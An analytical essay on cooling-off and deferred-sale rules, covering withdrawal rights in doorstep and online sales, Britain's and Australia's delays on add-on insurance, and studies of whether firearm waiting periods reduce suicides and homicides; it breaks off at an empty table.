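If buyers overestimate how easily they will back out, as Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, the right to withdraw may encourage the purchases it is meant to undo. In Sovern's survey, 31% of the sellers who answered thought the right made customers more willing to buy, while 58% thought it did not. An introduction agent in Victoria said the right "definitely helps" clients commit.

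### Does the right discipline sellers?

Low use could mean that cooling-off rights do little, or that sellers have stopped pressuring people who might cancel.

Before it adopted its rule, the Federal Trade Commission heard some evidence that sellers had changed their behaviour in states with cooling-off laws. Officials and consumer groups in several of these states said that complaints about doorstep selling had fallen sharply after the laws passed, and a group in Maryland said it had received none since. But these were impressions from supporters of the laws, with no comparison to states that had none. Michigan already had a law, and its consumer council still received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in a year. The buyer had tried to cancel within three business days in only seven of those cases.

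Cancellations may be rare because the right to withdraw already deters sellers from pressuring customers, just as a shop with a good alarm may never have a burglary. Sovern doubts that the right deters anyone, since dishonest sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens. But the deterrent depends on how many customers would cancel if a seller did pressure them, which the current cancellation rate doesn't show.

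A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from these studies, shows how high that number has to be. Suppose that a salesman puts pressure on people who would otherwise buy nothing. He makes €300 on each sale that lasts and loses €100 in time and paperwork on each one that the customer cancels. If a share q of these customers cancel, he gains from using pressure as long as

300(1 − q) > 100q,

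which is true whenever q is below 75%. Even if 70% of his victims cancel, he makes an average of €20 from each person he pressures. If each cancellation cost him €900, pressure would stop paying once more than 25% cancelled. So a right to a refund is a weak deterrent unless nearly all pressured customers use it or a cancellation costs the seller much more than the time he spent.

Rekaiti and Van den Bergh, law and economics scholars whom Sovern quotes, argue that attentive customers protect others from poor goods only if they are numerous enough to make selling those goods unprofitable. Attentive customers may cancel when they find something better, but if there are too few of them, the seller can refund them and go on selling poor goods to everyone else.

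Cancellations can lead sellers to change how they sell. A telecommunications company in Victoria found that 20% of its customers were cancelling while its sales staff used the cooling-off period to persuade people to sign. The company taught its staff to stop because the cancellations were costing it money, and the rate fell to 5%. But the sales tactic depended on the cooling-off period, so the right had helped to create the problem.

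The other company sold courses on how to become rich, at seminars where the audience had to buy on the day to get the lower price. The law on doorstep sales generally didn't cover seminars. Some of the company's forms offered a money-back guarantee in small print. Its representative told interviewers that the one time the company promoted the guarantee, about 70% of customers applied for a refund, so the company stopped promoting it. Customers clearly wanted to withdraw, and the company found it cheaper to keep them uninformed than to sell more honestly.

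Each of these accounts comes from one company describing itself, but they suggest that cancellations can push sellers who expect repeat business to behave better, while sellers who don't expect it have other ways to avoid cancellations. A low cancellation rate could come from either kind of seller.

Researchers would need to measure regret as well as cancellation to tell the two apart. If the right makes sellers behave better, buyers who have it should report less pressure and fewer unwanted purchases than similar buyers who don't, even if hardly anyone cancels. If it does little, both groups should report about the same amount of regret. One of the 1981 surveys made this kind of comparison for telephone sales and found that 76.6% of buyers were very satisfied in states with a cooling-off law, compared with 69.6% in states without one. The samples were small, and residents of states without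 the law were slightly more likely to think they had a right to cancel, so the difference is hard to attribute to the law.

The best evidence would come from tracking buyers before and after one place adopts the right, and over the same period in a place that doesn't. If the right changes how sellers behave, cancellations might be high at first and then fall as sellers learn that pressuring buyers no longer works, and regret should fall over the same period. Victoria introduced a three-day right for new cars in December 2008, which would have allowed such a study, although many buyers already believed they had the right.

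Regulators could also test the notice by randomly choosing some sellers to tell customers about the right in person. If cancellations rose, some customers must have been failing to cancel because they didn't know they could. Until someone runs such studies, the evidence suggests that the American three-day right does little for most buyers. It doesn't rule out a useful effect on some sellers, particularly those whose customers know about the right.

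### Should the law require it?

The economic argument for a right to return goods is strongest when buyers can't inspect them first. Suppose a coat costs an online shop €60 to supply. It fits four buyers in five, who each value it at €130, and is useless to the fifth. Without returns, the average order creates €44 of value, which is 0.8 × €130 minus €60. If the fifth buyer can send the coat back, and postage, handling and wear cost €25, each return recovers €35 and the average rises to €51.

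The gain disappears if the shop can't sell the coat again. This explains why the European rules exclude tailor-made suits, and why a seller of fresh fish complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2009. He said that by the time he could collect the fish from a customer who cancelled, he might as well let her keep it for free.

A full refund also encourages some wasteful returns. Suppose the coat costs €100 and fits, but the buyer finds it is worth only €80 to her. If postage costs her €10, she is €10 better off sending it back. But the coat is worth only €35 to the shop after the costs of the return, so together they lose €45. Some buyers may also abuse the right, for example by ordering a coat for a wedding and returning it the next day. Returns also cause pollution from transport and discarded goods, and some of the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale.

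Customers who never return anything help pay for those who do. If a shop bears €15 of the cost of each return and one order in five comes back, it must charge an extra €3.75 for every coat a customer keeps to cover that cost. Some of the customers who never return anything may not know they have the right to withdraw.

Charging people to cancel would reduce these problems, since a buyer who had to pay for the coat's loss in value would return it only if she valued it less than the shop did. But if the purpose is to stop sellers from pressuring buyers, the seller should bear the cost. Consumer Affairs Victoria points out that a trader who recovers all the costs of a cancelled sale has little reason to change his tactics. Its compromise is a fee that is low compared with the price and covers only part of the seller's costs. Victorian estate agents often didn't collect the fee because the paperwork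 wasn't worth it.

The value of returns doesn't by itself justify requiring them by law. A shop whose customers want to try things on has a reason to accept returns anyway, and a shop that refuses them can charge less. In the 1981 survey, 81% of the 53 executives who knew how their company had sold things before the federal rule said that customers could already cancel, usually for longer than three days. A compulsory right adds little to such policies, and it removes the option of a cheaper sale without returns.

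The case for making withdrawal rights compulsory is stronger when the seller profits from rushing the buyer. The seminar company had good reason not to offer a refund that most of its customers would want, and a buyer under pressure is in no position to bargain for one. A compulsory right is therefore easier to justify for doorstep and seminar sales than for ordinary online shopping, even though online shoppers probably use it more.

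The right has cost sellers less than opponents predicted. In the 1960s the general counsel of Amway, which sold household products door to door, warned Congress of the "total destruction of our industry". In 2010, 65% of the sellers who answered Sovern's question said the right had cost them nothing, and 18% said very little. But about half of the 1981 executives said the rule had cost their company something, mostly for paperwork, staff and stock, though many of them were recalling the expense of introducing it.

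Sovern warns that a right to withdraw that seldom helps consumers may do harm even if it costs little, because legislators may feel they have dealt with high-pressure selling and neglect remedies that would work better. Sellers can also use the right to defend their conduct. When First Alliance, which Sovern describes as a predatory lender, was sued over one of its loans, it pointed out in the press that the borrower had had two chances to cancel.

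## Does it matter who must act when the time runs out?

In 2018, Australian governments asked for views on how to protect people who buy extended warranties. The options in the *Consultation Regulation Impact Statement* (2018) included a right to cancel within ten working days and an opt-in process. Such rules can differ in their default at expiry, which is what happens if nobody acts before the time runs out. A customer with a right to cancel keeps the warranty if she does nothing. Under a deferred opt-in, she gets the warranty only if she confirms the purchase after a delay. Anyone who delays an act has to choose a default, whether the act is a purchase or a payment proposed by an AI agent.

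Suppose 100 people sign a contract on the doorstep and have a week to think about it. After a few days, 70 still want it and 30 don't. The table shows how many end up with a result they don't want if only some of them get round to acting.

| Share of people who act | Unwanted contracts that stand, if people must cancel | Wanted contracts that lapse, if people must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 70 |
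| 50% | 15 | 35 |
| 90% | 3 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If nobody acts, one rule produces 100 contracts and the other produces none, although both give people the same week and the same choice.

Which rule is better depends on how large the loss from each error is. Let L be the loss from an unwanted contract and G the loss from missing a wanted one. If the same share a of each group acts, the total loss is 30(1 − a)L under the right to cancel and 70(1 − a)G under the confirmation rule. Confirmation is therefore better if L is more than about 2.3 times G, for any a below 1.

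But the two groups may not be equally likely to act. Cancelling can mean an awkward conversation with a salesman, whereas a keen buyer has a reason to confirm. If 80% of the people who want the contract confirm it, but only 10% of those who don't would cancel, the confirmation rule loses 14 wanted contracts and the right to cancel leaves 27 unwanted ones. G may also be small, because a buyer who forgets to confirm can often buy the same thing a week later. But G is large if the buyer needed the product in the meantime, for example if it was home insurance and the house burned down.

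### The Deakin experiment

Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, describes an online survey that he and Josh Newton, both of Deakin University in Australia, ran with 759 consumers. Participants made an initial choice and then had a chance to change or confirm it. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) gives the results for three conditions:

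- **Cooling off.** Participants had to make contact if they wanted to change their minds. None did.
- **Opt-in without a prompt.** Participants had to make contact to confirm their decision. The Centre reports that 100% "did not change their initial decision".
- **Opt-in with a prompt.** Someone contacted the participants and asked whether they wanted to opt in. This time 70% kept their initial choice and 30% switched to an alternative offer.

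The Centre, an Australian consumer organisation, concludes that people who fail to cancel are not necessarily satisfied, since 30% preferred something else when asked. This is reasonable, but it is hard to judge how widely it applies because the Centre's summary does not describe the offers or give the size of each group.

The result for opt-in without a prompt is also ambiguous. It could mean that everyone confirmed, but the Centre then explains that people are highly unlikely to confirm a decision if they have to do so later, which suggests that nobody did. If nobody confirmed, a law that treats silence as withdrawal would have ended every contract, including those of the roughly 70% who would have kept their choice if asked. If everyone confirmed, it would have ended none. Either way, the need to confirm did not separate the purchases people wanted from those they didn't.

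Asking people did make a difference, but Harrison proposes a rule without that prompt. A contract signed at home would lapse unless the customer contacted the company 24 to 48 hours later, and the seller could not contact her in the meantime. The ban on contact protects her from more pressure but also removes the only thing that led anyone in the experiment to switch. A reminder from someone with no stake in the sale might prompt her without pressuring her, though none of the three groups received one.

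An online survey is also not much like a doorstep sale. Real customers sometimes cancel, as they did in Victoria, so the survey's figure of zero probably understates how often people use the right when their own money is at stake.

The Consumer Action Law Centre commissioned the study and had an interest in the result. During a review of Australian consumer law, the Consumer Action Law Centre (2016) argued that cooling-off protection was inadequate and that an opt-in approach would be "far more effective". It released the headline results before Harrison had delivered his full report. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but someone with no position on the law needs to replicate them using a real purchase.

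### Can a right to cancel increase pressured sales?

Hoeppner (2014), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a right to cancel gives sellers a reason to apply more pressure, because they need the customer to feel committed until the time runs out. A salesman might open with an expensive offer and then retreat to a cheaper one, so that the customer feels she should make a concession in return. He might also have her fill in the agreement herself, because people like to behave consistently with what they have already done.

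Cancelling takes effort too, and Hoeppner expects the effort and the feeling of commitment to reinforce each other. He predicts that too many people will sign doorstep contracts and too few will cancel them.

A right to cancel could leave more people with contracts. Suppose a salesman visits 100 households, and 20 would sign if they could not cancel. With a right to cancel, he tells people that signing is risk-free and works harder to make them feel committed, and 30 sign. If four of them cancel, 26 contracts remain, six more than without the right.

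Hoeppner's remedy is to presume that the customer has withdrawn unless she says otherwise. He compares this to German law on minors' contracts, which generally depend on a legal representative's consent. For a doorstep sale, the customer's future self would be the representative.

Parts of this argument rest on psychologists' experiments with several of the sales techniques, including the retreat from a large request to a smaller one. But in one experiment that Hoeppner describes, people who agreed to a small request and did not have to carry it out were not significantly more likely to agree to a larger one later. If the same holds for sales, a quick signature may commit a customer less than filling in the form does. Hoeppner also cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found that salespeople had customers fill in the agreement because of cooling-off laws. That supports the claim that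 sellers adapt, but it doesn't show how many more contracts survive as a result.

Hoeppner conjectures, based on behavioural research and economic theory, that the commitment outlasts the time to cancel and that this leaves too many contracts in force. Sovern found that few customers use cooling-off rights, which fits this prediction but doesn't confirm it, since satisfied customers don't cancel either.

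There is better evidence that defaults affect how many people keep paying for something. In a large randomized experiment with a European newspaper, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023) varied whether a cheap trial subscription renewed automatically at full price. About half of the readers who took the auto-renewing offer went on to pay full price. Zizzo (2012) found in a laboratory experiment that people buying services often stuck with a default that was worse for them, partly because they weren't paying attention.

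But the newspaper experiment also counts against part of Hoeppner's prediction. Fewer readers took the trial when it renewed automatically, so some of those who declined seem to have foreseen that they would forget to cancel. A householder with a salesman in front of her has less chance to think this through, and she may trust his assurance that she can always cancel.

### Britain's delay on car insurance sales

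If a thief steals a two-year-old car, ordinary insurance may pay less than the owner paid for it or still owes on it. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance pays the difference. Car dealers sell most of it as an add-on to the car. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that add-on policies paid out £10 for every £100 in premiums between 2008 and 2012, and that 59% of buyers had not considered the insurance before the day they bought it.

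In September 2015 the FCA introduced a deferred opt-in. Dealers had to give customers written information, including the fact that they could buy the insurance elsewhere, and then wait two clear days before concluding the sale. A dealer who gave a customer this information on Monday could conclude the sale on Thursday at the earliest, but the customer could contact the dealer to complete it on Tuesday.

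*An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) measured the results for the FCA with data from 41 firms. Prices in the table are inflation-adjusted averages. The last two rows give the claims paid in a policy's first twelve months as a share of its price.

| | Year before the rule | First year after | Second year after |
|---|---|---|---|
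| Policies sold by car dealers | 1,012,000 | 946,000 | 996,000 |
| Policies bought separately | 61,000 | 85,000 | 96,000 |
| Price from a dealer | £375 | £379 | £387 |
| Price when bought separately | £186 | £176 | £162 |
| Claims on dealers' policies | 2.5% | 3.1% | Not measured |
| Claims on separate policies | 2.0% | 2.5% | Not measured |

Dealers' sales of GAP insurance fell by only 6% in the first year, but more people were buying cars on credit, which would normally have increased demand for it. To allow for this, Brauner and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison with tyre and wheel insurance, another add-on, which dealers could still sell on the spot. They estimate that the rule reduced dealers' sales of GAP insurance by 19% (95% confidence interval 16% to 23%).

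Sales of the two products followed similar trends before 2015, which supports the comparison. But the estimate is too high if dealers switched to promoting tyre and wheel cover once they could no longer sell GAP on the spot.

The FCA had expected many customers to buy a cheaper policy elsewhere, but few did. Even if every extra separate policy went to someone who would otherwise have bought from a dealer, these customers would account for only 8% to 13% of the fall. Most of the others bought no GAP insurance. In NFDA's *FCA publishes evaluation paper on GAP*, the dealers' association also attributed the fall partly to the wait, which it said led customers not to buy instead of shopping around.

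The rule barely affected dealers' prices. Brauner and colleagues estimate that prices were 2% to 3% lower than they would have been without it, but advise caution about attributing even that difference to the rule. Dealers kept 58% of the price before the rule and 56% after it.

It is also unclear from the sales data how much of the effect came from the default, because the rule changed the information and the timing at the same time. In a 2018 survey of 1,000 car buyers, 63% of those who had bought GAP insurance from a dealer believed they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it. Some dealers may have ignored the rule, or customers may have confused the day they decided with the day they signed.

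### Were the lost sales mistakes?

Brauner and colleagues think the fall in sales was good for consumers overall. They acknowledge that some of the lost customers may have valued the insurance correctly, for example because they wanted peace of mind or preferred to buy in person, and that they do not know how many did.

The size of the fall in purchases doesn't show whether the delay stopped mistakes or sound purchases. Suppose that 20 of every 100 purchases before the rule were mistakes, and that purchases then fell by 19. The delay could have stopped 19 mistakes and no sound purchases. But if people forgot to go back to the dealer, and were equally likely to forget whether or not they needed the insurance, the delay stopped about 4 mistakes and 15 sound purchases. Michel and Stenzel (2018) address the general problem in *Policy Evaluation in Behavioral Models*, where they work out what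 data researchers would need to judge cooling-off policies when buyers have projection bias.

Claims offer a partial test. If the delay mainly put off people who had little use for the insurance, the remaining customers should claim more often. The share of dealers' policies with a claim in the first year did rise, from 0.7% to 0.9%. That is about what would happen if none of the lost 19% would have claimed.

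But the value of claims relative to price rose by about a quarter on both dealers' policies and separate policies, which had no compulsory delay. On dealers' policies, the ratio had already been rising before the rule, from 1.2% for those sold in September 2013 to 2.9% for those sold in August 2015. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the delay prevented the sales it should have. And someone who never claims has not necessarily made a mistake, since insurance also protects people whose cars are never stolen.

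Among survey respondents who had intended to buy GAP insurance, remembered a delay and did not buy, about 40% said they had changed their minds during the process. The group was small, and the other 60% may include people who never got round to buying it.

Brauner and colleagues estimate that consumers gained £26 million to £28 million a year, compared with a continuing cost to firms of £1.4 million. But they assume that a fifth of dealers' sales before the rule were mistakes, twice the share in the FCA's original forecast, and they use the fall in sales to estimate how many of these mistakes the rule prevented. Their estimate is therefore not evidence that the lost sales were mistakes, because they assumed this when calculating it.

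The delay did not resolve the FCA's concerns about value for money. In February 2024, a group of insurers agreed to stop selling GAP insurance at the FCA's request while it investigated whether the product offered fair value, according to Insurance Post's *FCA reveals pendulum swing in Gap payouts*. A delay gives customers a chance to refuse a poor product but does not improve the product.

### Australia's exemptions

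Australia adopted a longer delay for a wider range of add-on insurance. According to ASIC (2021), the country's financial regulator, Parliament passed the rule after a national inquiry found poor-value products and unfair selling, and it took effect on 5 October 2021. The Australian Treasury's *Deferred sales model for add-on insurance* (2020) explains that a seller must wait at least four clear days after the customer commits to the main purchase, such as a car, before selling the add-on insurance. The four days start only once the customer has received the information that ASIC requires.

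Sellers like to combine the decision to buy the insurance with the decision to buy the main product, and the wait separates the two. BETA's *Slowing down to add it up* (2025), a report from the Australian government's behavioural economics team, points out that a customer judges the price of the insurance against the much larger price of the main product. She may also find it harder to refuse a salesperson she has built a rapport with.

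Insurers worried that a delay would leave some people without cover they needed. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Deferred Sales Model a Win for Insurers, Consumers* names motor, home and contents insurance as essential products that raised this concern. The rule does not apply to comprehensive car insurance, and regulations exempt other classes. This makes sense if the aim is to balance the risk of buying unneeded cover against the risk of going without needed cover. A driver who forgets to insure her car at all risks its whole value, whereas forgetting GAP insurance risks only part of it.

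The regulatory exemptions were due to expire on 5 October 2026, and Bright Law's *Add-on Insurance Deferred Sales Model extension* describes draft regulations to extend them until 2031. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of how the Australian rule changed sales, prices or claims. The exemptions would allow a useful comparison, because insurers can sell exempt add-on policies immediately but must wait four days to sell others.

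## Do delays on firearm purchases prevent deaths?

A gun bought in a crisis can lead to a death, a more serious harm than the few hundred pounds a driver loses by buying GAP insurance by mistake. Most studies find that waiting periods reduce gun suicides, with estimates from 2% to 13%, but studies of homicide disagree with each other.

### Whom can a delay affect?

A background check can take minutes, and it stops buyers who cannot legally own a gun. A waiting period also delays buyers who pass the check.

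From February 1994 to November 1998, the federal Brady Act required a background check on people who bought handguns from licensed dealers, and a five-day wait so that local police had time to run it (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017, *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*). A national instant check then made the wait unnecessary for that purpose, and many states dropped their waiting periods.

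A delay can prevent a suicide only if the person has no gun at home or otherwise within reach and tries to buy one from a seller the law covers. The crisis must then pass, or someone must step in, before the wait ends.

These conditions limit how much a delay can achieve. If a five-day wait cuts gun suicides by 12%, then without the wait about one gun suicide in eight must have involved a gun bought less than five days earlier, unless the wait also led some people to give up the purchase for good. Researchers could check this by linking sales records to death records in states without a wait. The main studies instead compare death rates across whole states or counties.

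Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, describe a study that used linked records on about 28.8 million adults in California between 2004 and 2016. Men who became handgun owners died by gun suicide at about 8 times the rate of other men, and women who did so at about 35 times the rate of other women. Some may have bought the gun because they were already suicidal. But the risk of suicide fell when people gave up their guns by roughly as much as it rose when people acquired them, which suggests that access to a gun itself raises the risk.

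California had a waiting period throughout those years, dating from 1965 (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026, *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*). Most of the new owners had presumably waited for their guns, yet their risk was still far higher than other people's. A waiting period may get someone through one crisis, but they will still have the gun during the next.

### Why might a few days matter?

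The case for a delay depends on the claims that suicidal crises often pass quickly and that attempts with a gun are unusually likely to kill. The evidence for the first claim is mostly indirect. Purtle and colleagues note that impulsivity often plays a role in suicidal behaviour and that people largely use whatever method is at hand. The finding that terminally ill patients' will to live can swing widely within twelve hours also offers indirect support, but it does not come from people buying guns.

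On violence against others, Luca and colleagues cite a study by Card and Dahl, who found that domestic violence rose 10% after the local football team lost a game it was expected to win. That kind of anger presumably fades within days.

None of this evidence shows how long a crisis lasts in someone who sets out to buy a gun. Going to a dealer, passing a background check and paying take effort, so these buyers may be less impulsive than people who use a gun they already own. Anyone with a settled plan will still have it after three days. The best length for a wait depends heavily on how fast people change their minds, and nobody seems to have measured this directly in gun buyers.

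The evidence on lethality is much firmer. According to Purtle and colleagues, about 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with a little over half for the two other methods they consider.

A delay could save lives without reducing the number of attempts if people switched to less lethal methods. Suppose 100 people would have attempted suicide with a gun, and 90 would have died. If a delay led all of them to use a method that is fatal 55% of the time, 55 would die. If half of them instead made no attempt, about 28 would die. This arithmetic may exaggerate the benefit, because people who choose a gun may be more determined than average and so more likely to die whatever method they use.

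### How much do gun suicides fall?

Luca and colleagues compiled every change to state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes elsewhere, adjusting for poverty, alcohol consumption, background-check laws and other factors. Gun suicides were 7% to 11% lower with a waiting period, or 22 to 35 fewer deaths a year in the average state.

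That conclusion no longer held when Luca and colleagues allowed each state's suicide rate to follow its own straight-line trend. This may be because suicide was already falling faster, or rising more slowly, in the states that adopted waits. But a trend line can also absorb part of a real effect that builds up over several years, so the result does not prove that waits have no effect on suicide.

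They then looked only at 1990 to 1998, when the Brady Act imposed a wait on 19 states that had not chosen one. This is a better test because states that choose a wait may be reacting to a rise in deaths or passing other measures at the same time. Gun suicides fell by 6%, or 17 a year in the average state.

Ludwig and Cook had studied the same law in 2000 by comparing states that were subject to it with states that were exempt. Luca and colleagues object that some states in the first group already had waits and checks, and that others introduced an instant check and no wait. The two teams classify 16 states differently. Counting states with no new wait as if they had one makes the estimated effect smaller. If a wait cuts suicides by 6% but a third of the states in the group had no new wait, the average fall is 4%.

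Researchers still disagree on how many states the Act affected. Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025), a blog post about a paper by Arnold and Priestley, puts the number at 21 rather than 19.

Edwards and co-authors studied changes in state laws between 1990 and 2013 and, according to Hadah and colleagues, found 2% to 7% fewer gun suicides where buyers had to wait for a handgun. Edwards estimated that adopting a delay in the 32 states without one would prevent about 600 deaths a year (Medical Xpress, 2018).

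Arnold and Priestley (2025) also relied mainly on the Brady Act. They found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%, according to *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from the social-science data archive ICPSR.

Two estimates from 2026 are larger. A study in *JAMA Network Open* linked waiting periods to a 13% lower rate of gun suicide, according to the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026). It also linked handgun permits to a 7% lower rate and concealed-carry licences to a 9% lower rate.

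These findings are associations, and states with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns already. RAND (2026), a research organisation that has reviewed gun-policy studies for a decade, found that household gun ownership accounts for 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. Researchers can therefore easily mistake part of that difference for an effect of waiting periods.

The other large estimate, a fall of 12%, comes from Hadah and colleagues.

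| Study | Comparison | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, long period | All changes in state laws, 1970–2014 | 7–11% lower, but not when states have their own trends | Gun homicides 17% lower |
| Luca and colleagues, short period | States where the Brady Act created a wait, 1990–1998 | 6% lower | Gun homicides 17% lower |
| Edwards and co-authors | Changes in state laws, 1990–2013 | 2–7% lower | No effect |
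| Arnold and Priestley | Mainly the Brady Act, with distance to states without a wait | 5% lower | – |
| Hadah and colleagues | States that adopted a wait against states that had not, 1959–2019 | 12% lower | – |

### Testing the largest estimate

Hadah and colleagues used 61 years of county death records to compare ten states that adopted and kept a waiting period with thirteen that never had one. They predicted what the suicide rate in counties with a waiting period would have been without the law, based on counties that had none, and took the difference between the actual and predicted rates as the law's effect. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 0.92 per 100,000 people a year.

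They also report much larger falls among white people (37%) and people aged 55 and over (40%). Dividing the absolute fall in each group's rate by its percentage fall gives the implied baseline rate, which the table compares with the average rate in the counties that adopted a wait. All rates are gun suicides per 100,000 people a year.

| Group | Reported fall | Implied baseline | Average in adopting counties |
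|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.92 (12%) | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Men | 1.5 (11%) | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| White people | 14.4 (37%) | 39 | 12.6 |
| Aged 55 and over | 25 (40%) | 62.5 | 18.6 |

The first two rows make sense. In the last two, the reported fall is larger than the average rate. The averages include the years after adoption, so the rate before adoption could have been somewhat higher, but it seems unlikely to have been three times as high.

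The results also conflict with each other. The paper reports that the gun suicide rate fell by 14.4 among white people but by less than 1 overall. White people made up well over half of the population throughout the period, so a fall of 14.4 among them would have lowered the overall rate by more than 7, unless gun suicides had risen sharply among everyone else.

The averaging method may explain this. The formula gives every county the same weight regardless of population. One death in a county with 500 residents over 55 produces a rate of 200 per 100,000, and a few such counties can dominate the result. The rates for people over 55 do vary widely, with a standard deviation of 221 around an average of 25.

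Hadah and colleagues urge caution about the size of these two results. They report a p-value of 0.18 for the older group, so chance could easily have produced a difference that large. But they report the 40% fall in the abstract without this warning.

Their analysis of the length of the wait has the same problem. Each extra day appears to reduce gun suicides among people over 55 by 5.6 per 100,000, so a five-day wait would prevent 28 per 100,000, which is more than actually occur. For the whole population, each extra day prevents 0.063 deaths per 100,000. At that rate, a wait would have to last nearly fifteen days to prevent 0.92 deaths per 100,000, but Luca and colleagues describe waits of two to seven days as typical.

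None of this refutes the 12% estimate for the whole population, though there are better reasons to doubt it. The estimate is consistent with the average rates, several other estimation methods gave similar results, and there was no effect on deaths from causes other than suicide.

States often pass several gun laws at once, and the analysis attributes the whole change to the waiting period. Suicides without a gun also fell among men, white people and older people. One would not expect a delay in buying a gun to cause that decline unless some people who planned to use another method tried to get a gun first. Hadah and colleagues suggest this possibility but acknowledge that other policies may have been reducing suicide at the same time.

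The evidence from states that repealed their waiting periods is weaker. Gun suicides rose by 4.5% in eight states that did so, relative to six that kept theirs, but other suicides rose by 12.6%. If the repeals had caused the change, gun suicides should have risen more than other suicides. Something else was probably raising suicides in those states, and it could account for the whole 4.5%.

The estimate that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year is also misleading. It matches the result of applying a fall of 0.92 per 100,000 to the US population of about 330 million. But most states have no waiting period, so at best the estimate is how many deaths would be prevented if every state had one. Even that assumes that the effect in the average county, which has a small population, is a good guide to the effect on the average person.

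An effect of 2% to 7% is more believable. It fits the studies of the Brady Act, which gave states less choice about when the wait began, and it doesn't require so many people to have acted within days of buying a gun.

It is also unclear how the benefit of delays varies with age. Hadah and colleagues describe a 2023 paper in which Donohue, Cai and Ravi used differences by age in handgun delay laws and found that the benefit was concentrated among younger people. This makes sense if younger people are less likely to own a gun already. The 2026 result for older people points the other way, but it is too unreliable to be strong evidence against the 2023 finding.

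### Why do the homicide findings conflict?

Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%, both over the longer study period and in the Brady years. They estimate that the states with waiting periods in 2014 avoided about 750 gun homicides a year, and that extending the policy to the other states would prevent another 910. Edwards and co-authors, however, found that waiting periods did not prevent homicides.

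The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it seems, because they rely partly on the same events. The Brady years fall within the longer period, and 19 of the 44 states that had a waiting period at some point (counting the District of Columbia) had one only because of the Brady Act.

Homicide rates also changed rapidly in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to waiting periods. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for policing tactics, drug use or exposure to lead. If any of these changed differently in the states that gained a waiting period, the estimated effect of the law would include the effect of that difference. Small changes in the years covered could then produce quite different estimates.

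They reply that homicides without a gun did not change significantly, whereas a general fall in crime should have reduced homicides both with and without a gun. But this rules out only causes that affect all homicides. A change in drug markets or policing that mainly affected shootings would produce the same pattern.

Studies may disagree partly because they define waiting periods differently. Luca and colleagues count five states that required a permit for both dealer and private sales as having waiting periods, because getting a permit takes time. A permit system can also screen out dangerous buyers, and RAND reports growing confidence that such systems reduce homicides. However, Luca and colleagues found in a separate check that the effect was not limited to states with permits.

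A fall of 17% is also a lot to expect from a short delay. About one in six gun homicides would have to depend on a handgun purchase that a few days' wait would prevent or postpone until the danger had passed. Luca and colleagues suggest that waits may deter some buyers with a temporary motive for violence, but they do not show that such buyers commit close to a sixth of gun homicides. Waits could reduce gun homicides, but probably by less than 17%.

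### Do people find another way?

Edwards and co-authors found that gun suicides fell without a matching rise in other suicides. Luca and colleagues were less sure, because some versions of their analysis suggested that some people switched to other methods.

Arnold and Priestley's figures do not show whether some people switched to other methods. Guns account for about half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides should reduce all suicides by about 2.5% if nobody switches, but they found a 2% reduction. The difference could mean that suicides by other methods offset a fifth of the fall in gun suicides, or it could come from rounding.

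People may have switched methods even if a study finds no significant rise in non-gun suicides. Suppose a wait reduces gun suicides by 5%, or 0.38 per 100,000, in the counties that Hadah and colleagues studied. If everyone the law stopped used a method that is fatal 55% of the time, non-gun suicides would rise by about 0.23 per 100,000, or 4% of their existing rate. Studies of whole states could easily miss a rise that small. Purtle and colleagues warn that studies of suicide policy often have too little data to detect real effects.

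Evidence from other restrictions is mixed. Purtle and colleagues cite an analysis of barriers that cities put on bridges and at other places where people often died by suicide. After the barriers went up, suicides fell by 86% at those places and rose by 44% at nearby ones, and the total fell by 28%.

Making household gas less poisonous reduced suicides by gas, but *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reports that suicides by other methods then rose in eight of thirteen countries. In contrast, bans on the most dangerous pesticides reduced suicide overall.

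Steeg and colleagues found that gun restrictions had small effects, and that the evidence was weak. They describe an older review of research on young people, including several Canadian studies. Five of its six gun studies found fewer gun suicides after restrictions, but overall suicide rates did not fall. The reviewers thought this might be because few young people in those countries used guns. If so, the result is a poor guide to the United States, where guns account for more than half of suicides.

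All of these measures were lasting restrictions, whereas a waiting period ends after a few days. Someone who gets through the crisis without turning to another method can still collect the gun. The comparison is therefore some evidence about whether people switch methods in the short term, but it probably overstates how many deaths a delay can prevent.

People can also avoid a waiting period by buying a gun in another state. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, which suggests that some people near a border buy their guns on the other side. ICPSR concludes that a regional or national rule would work better than separate state laws. The finding also means that a statewide average understates the delay's effect where people can't easily avoid it.

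A waiting period that covers only handguns still lets buyers get a rifle or shotgun immediately. Only nine states have had a wait for rifles and shotguns at any time since 1970, according to Luca and colleagues.

### How RAND rates the evidence

RAND published the fifth and last scheduled edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, its review of gun-policy research, in January 2026. It draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. Its ratings describe how confident the reviewers are that a law has an effect, not how large the effect is.

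For waiting periods, Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports these ratings:

| Outcome | Evidence that waiting periods reduce it |
|---|---|
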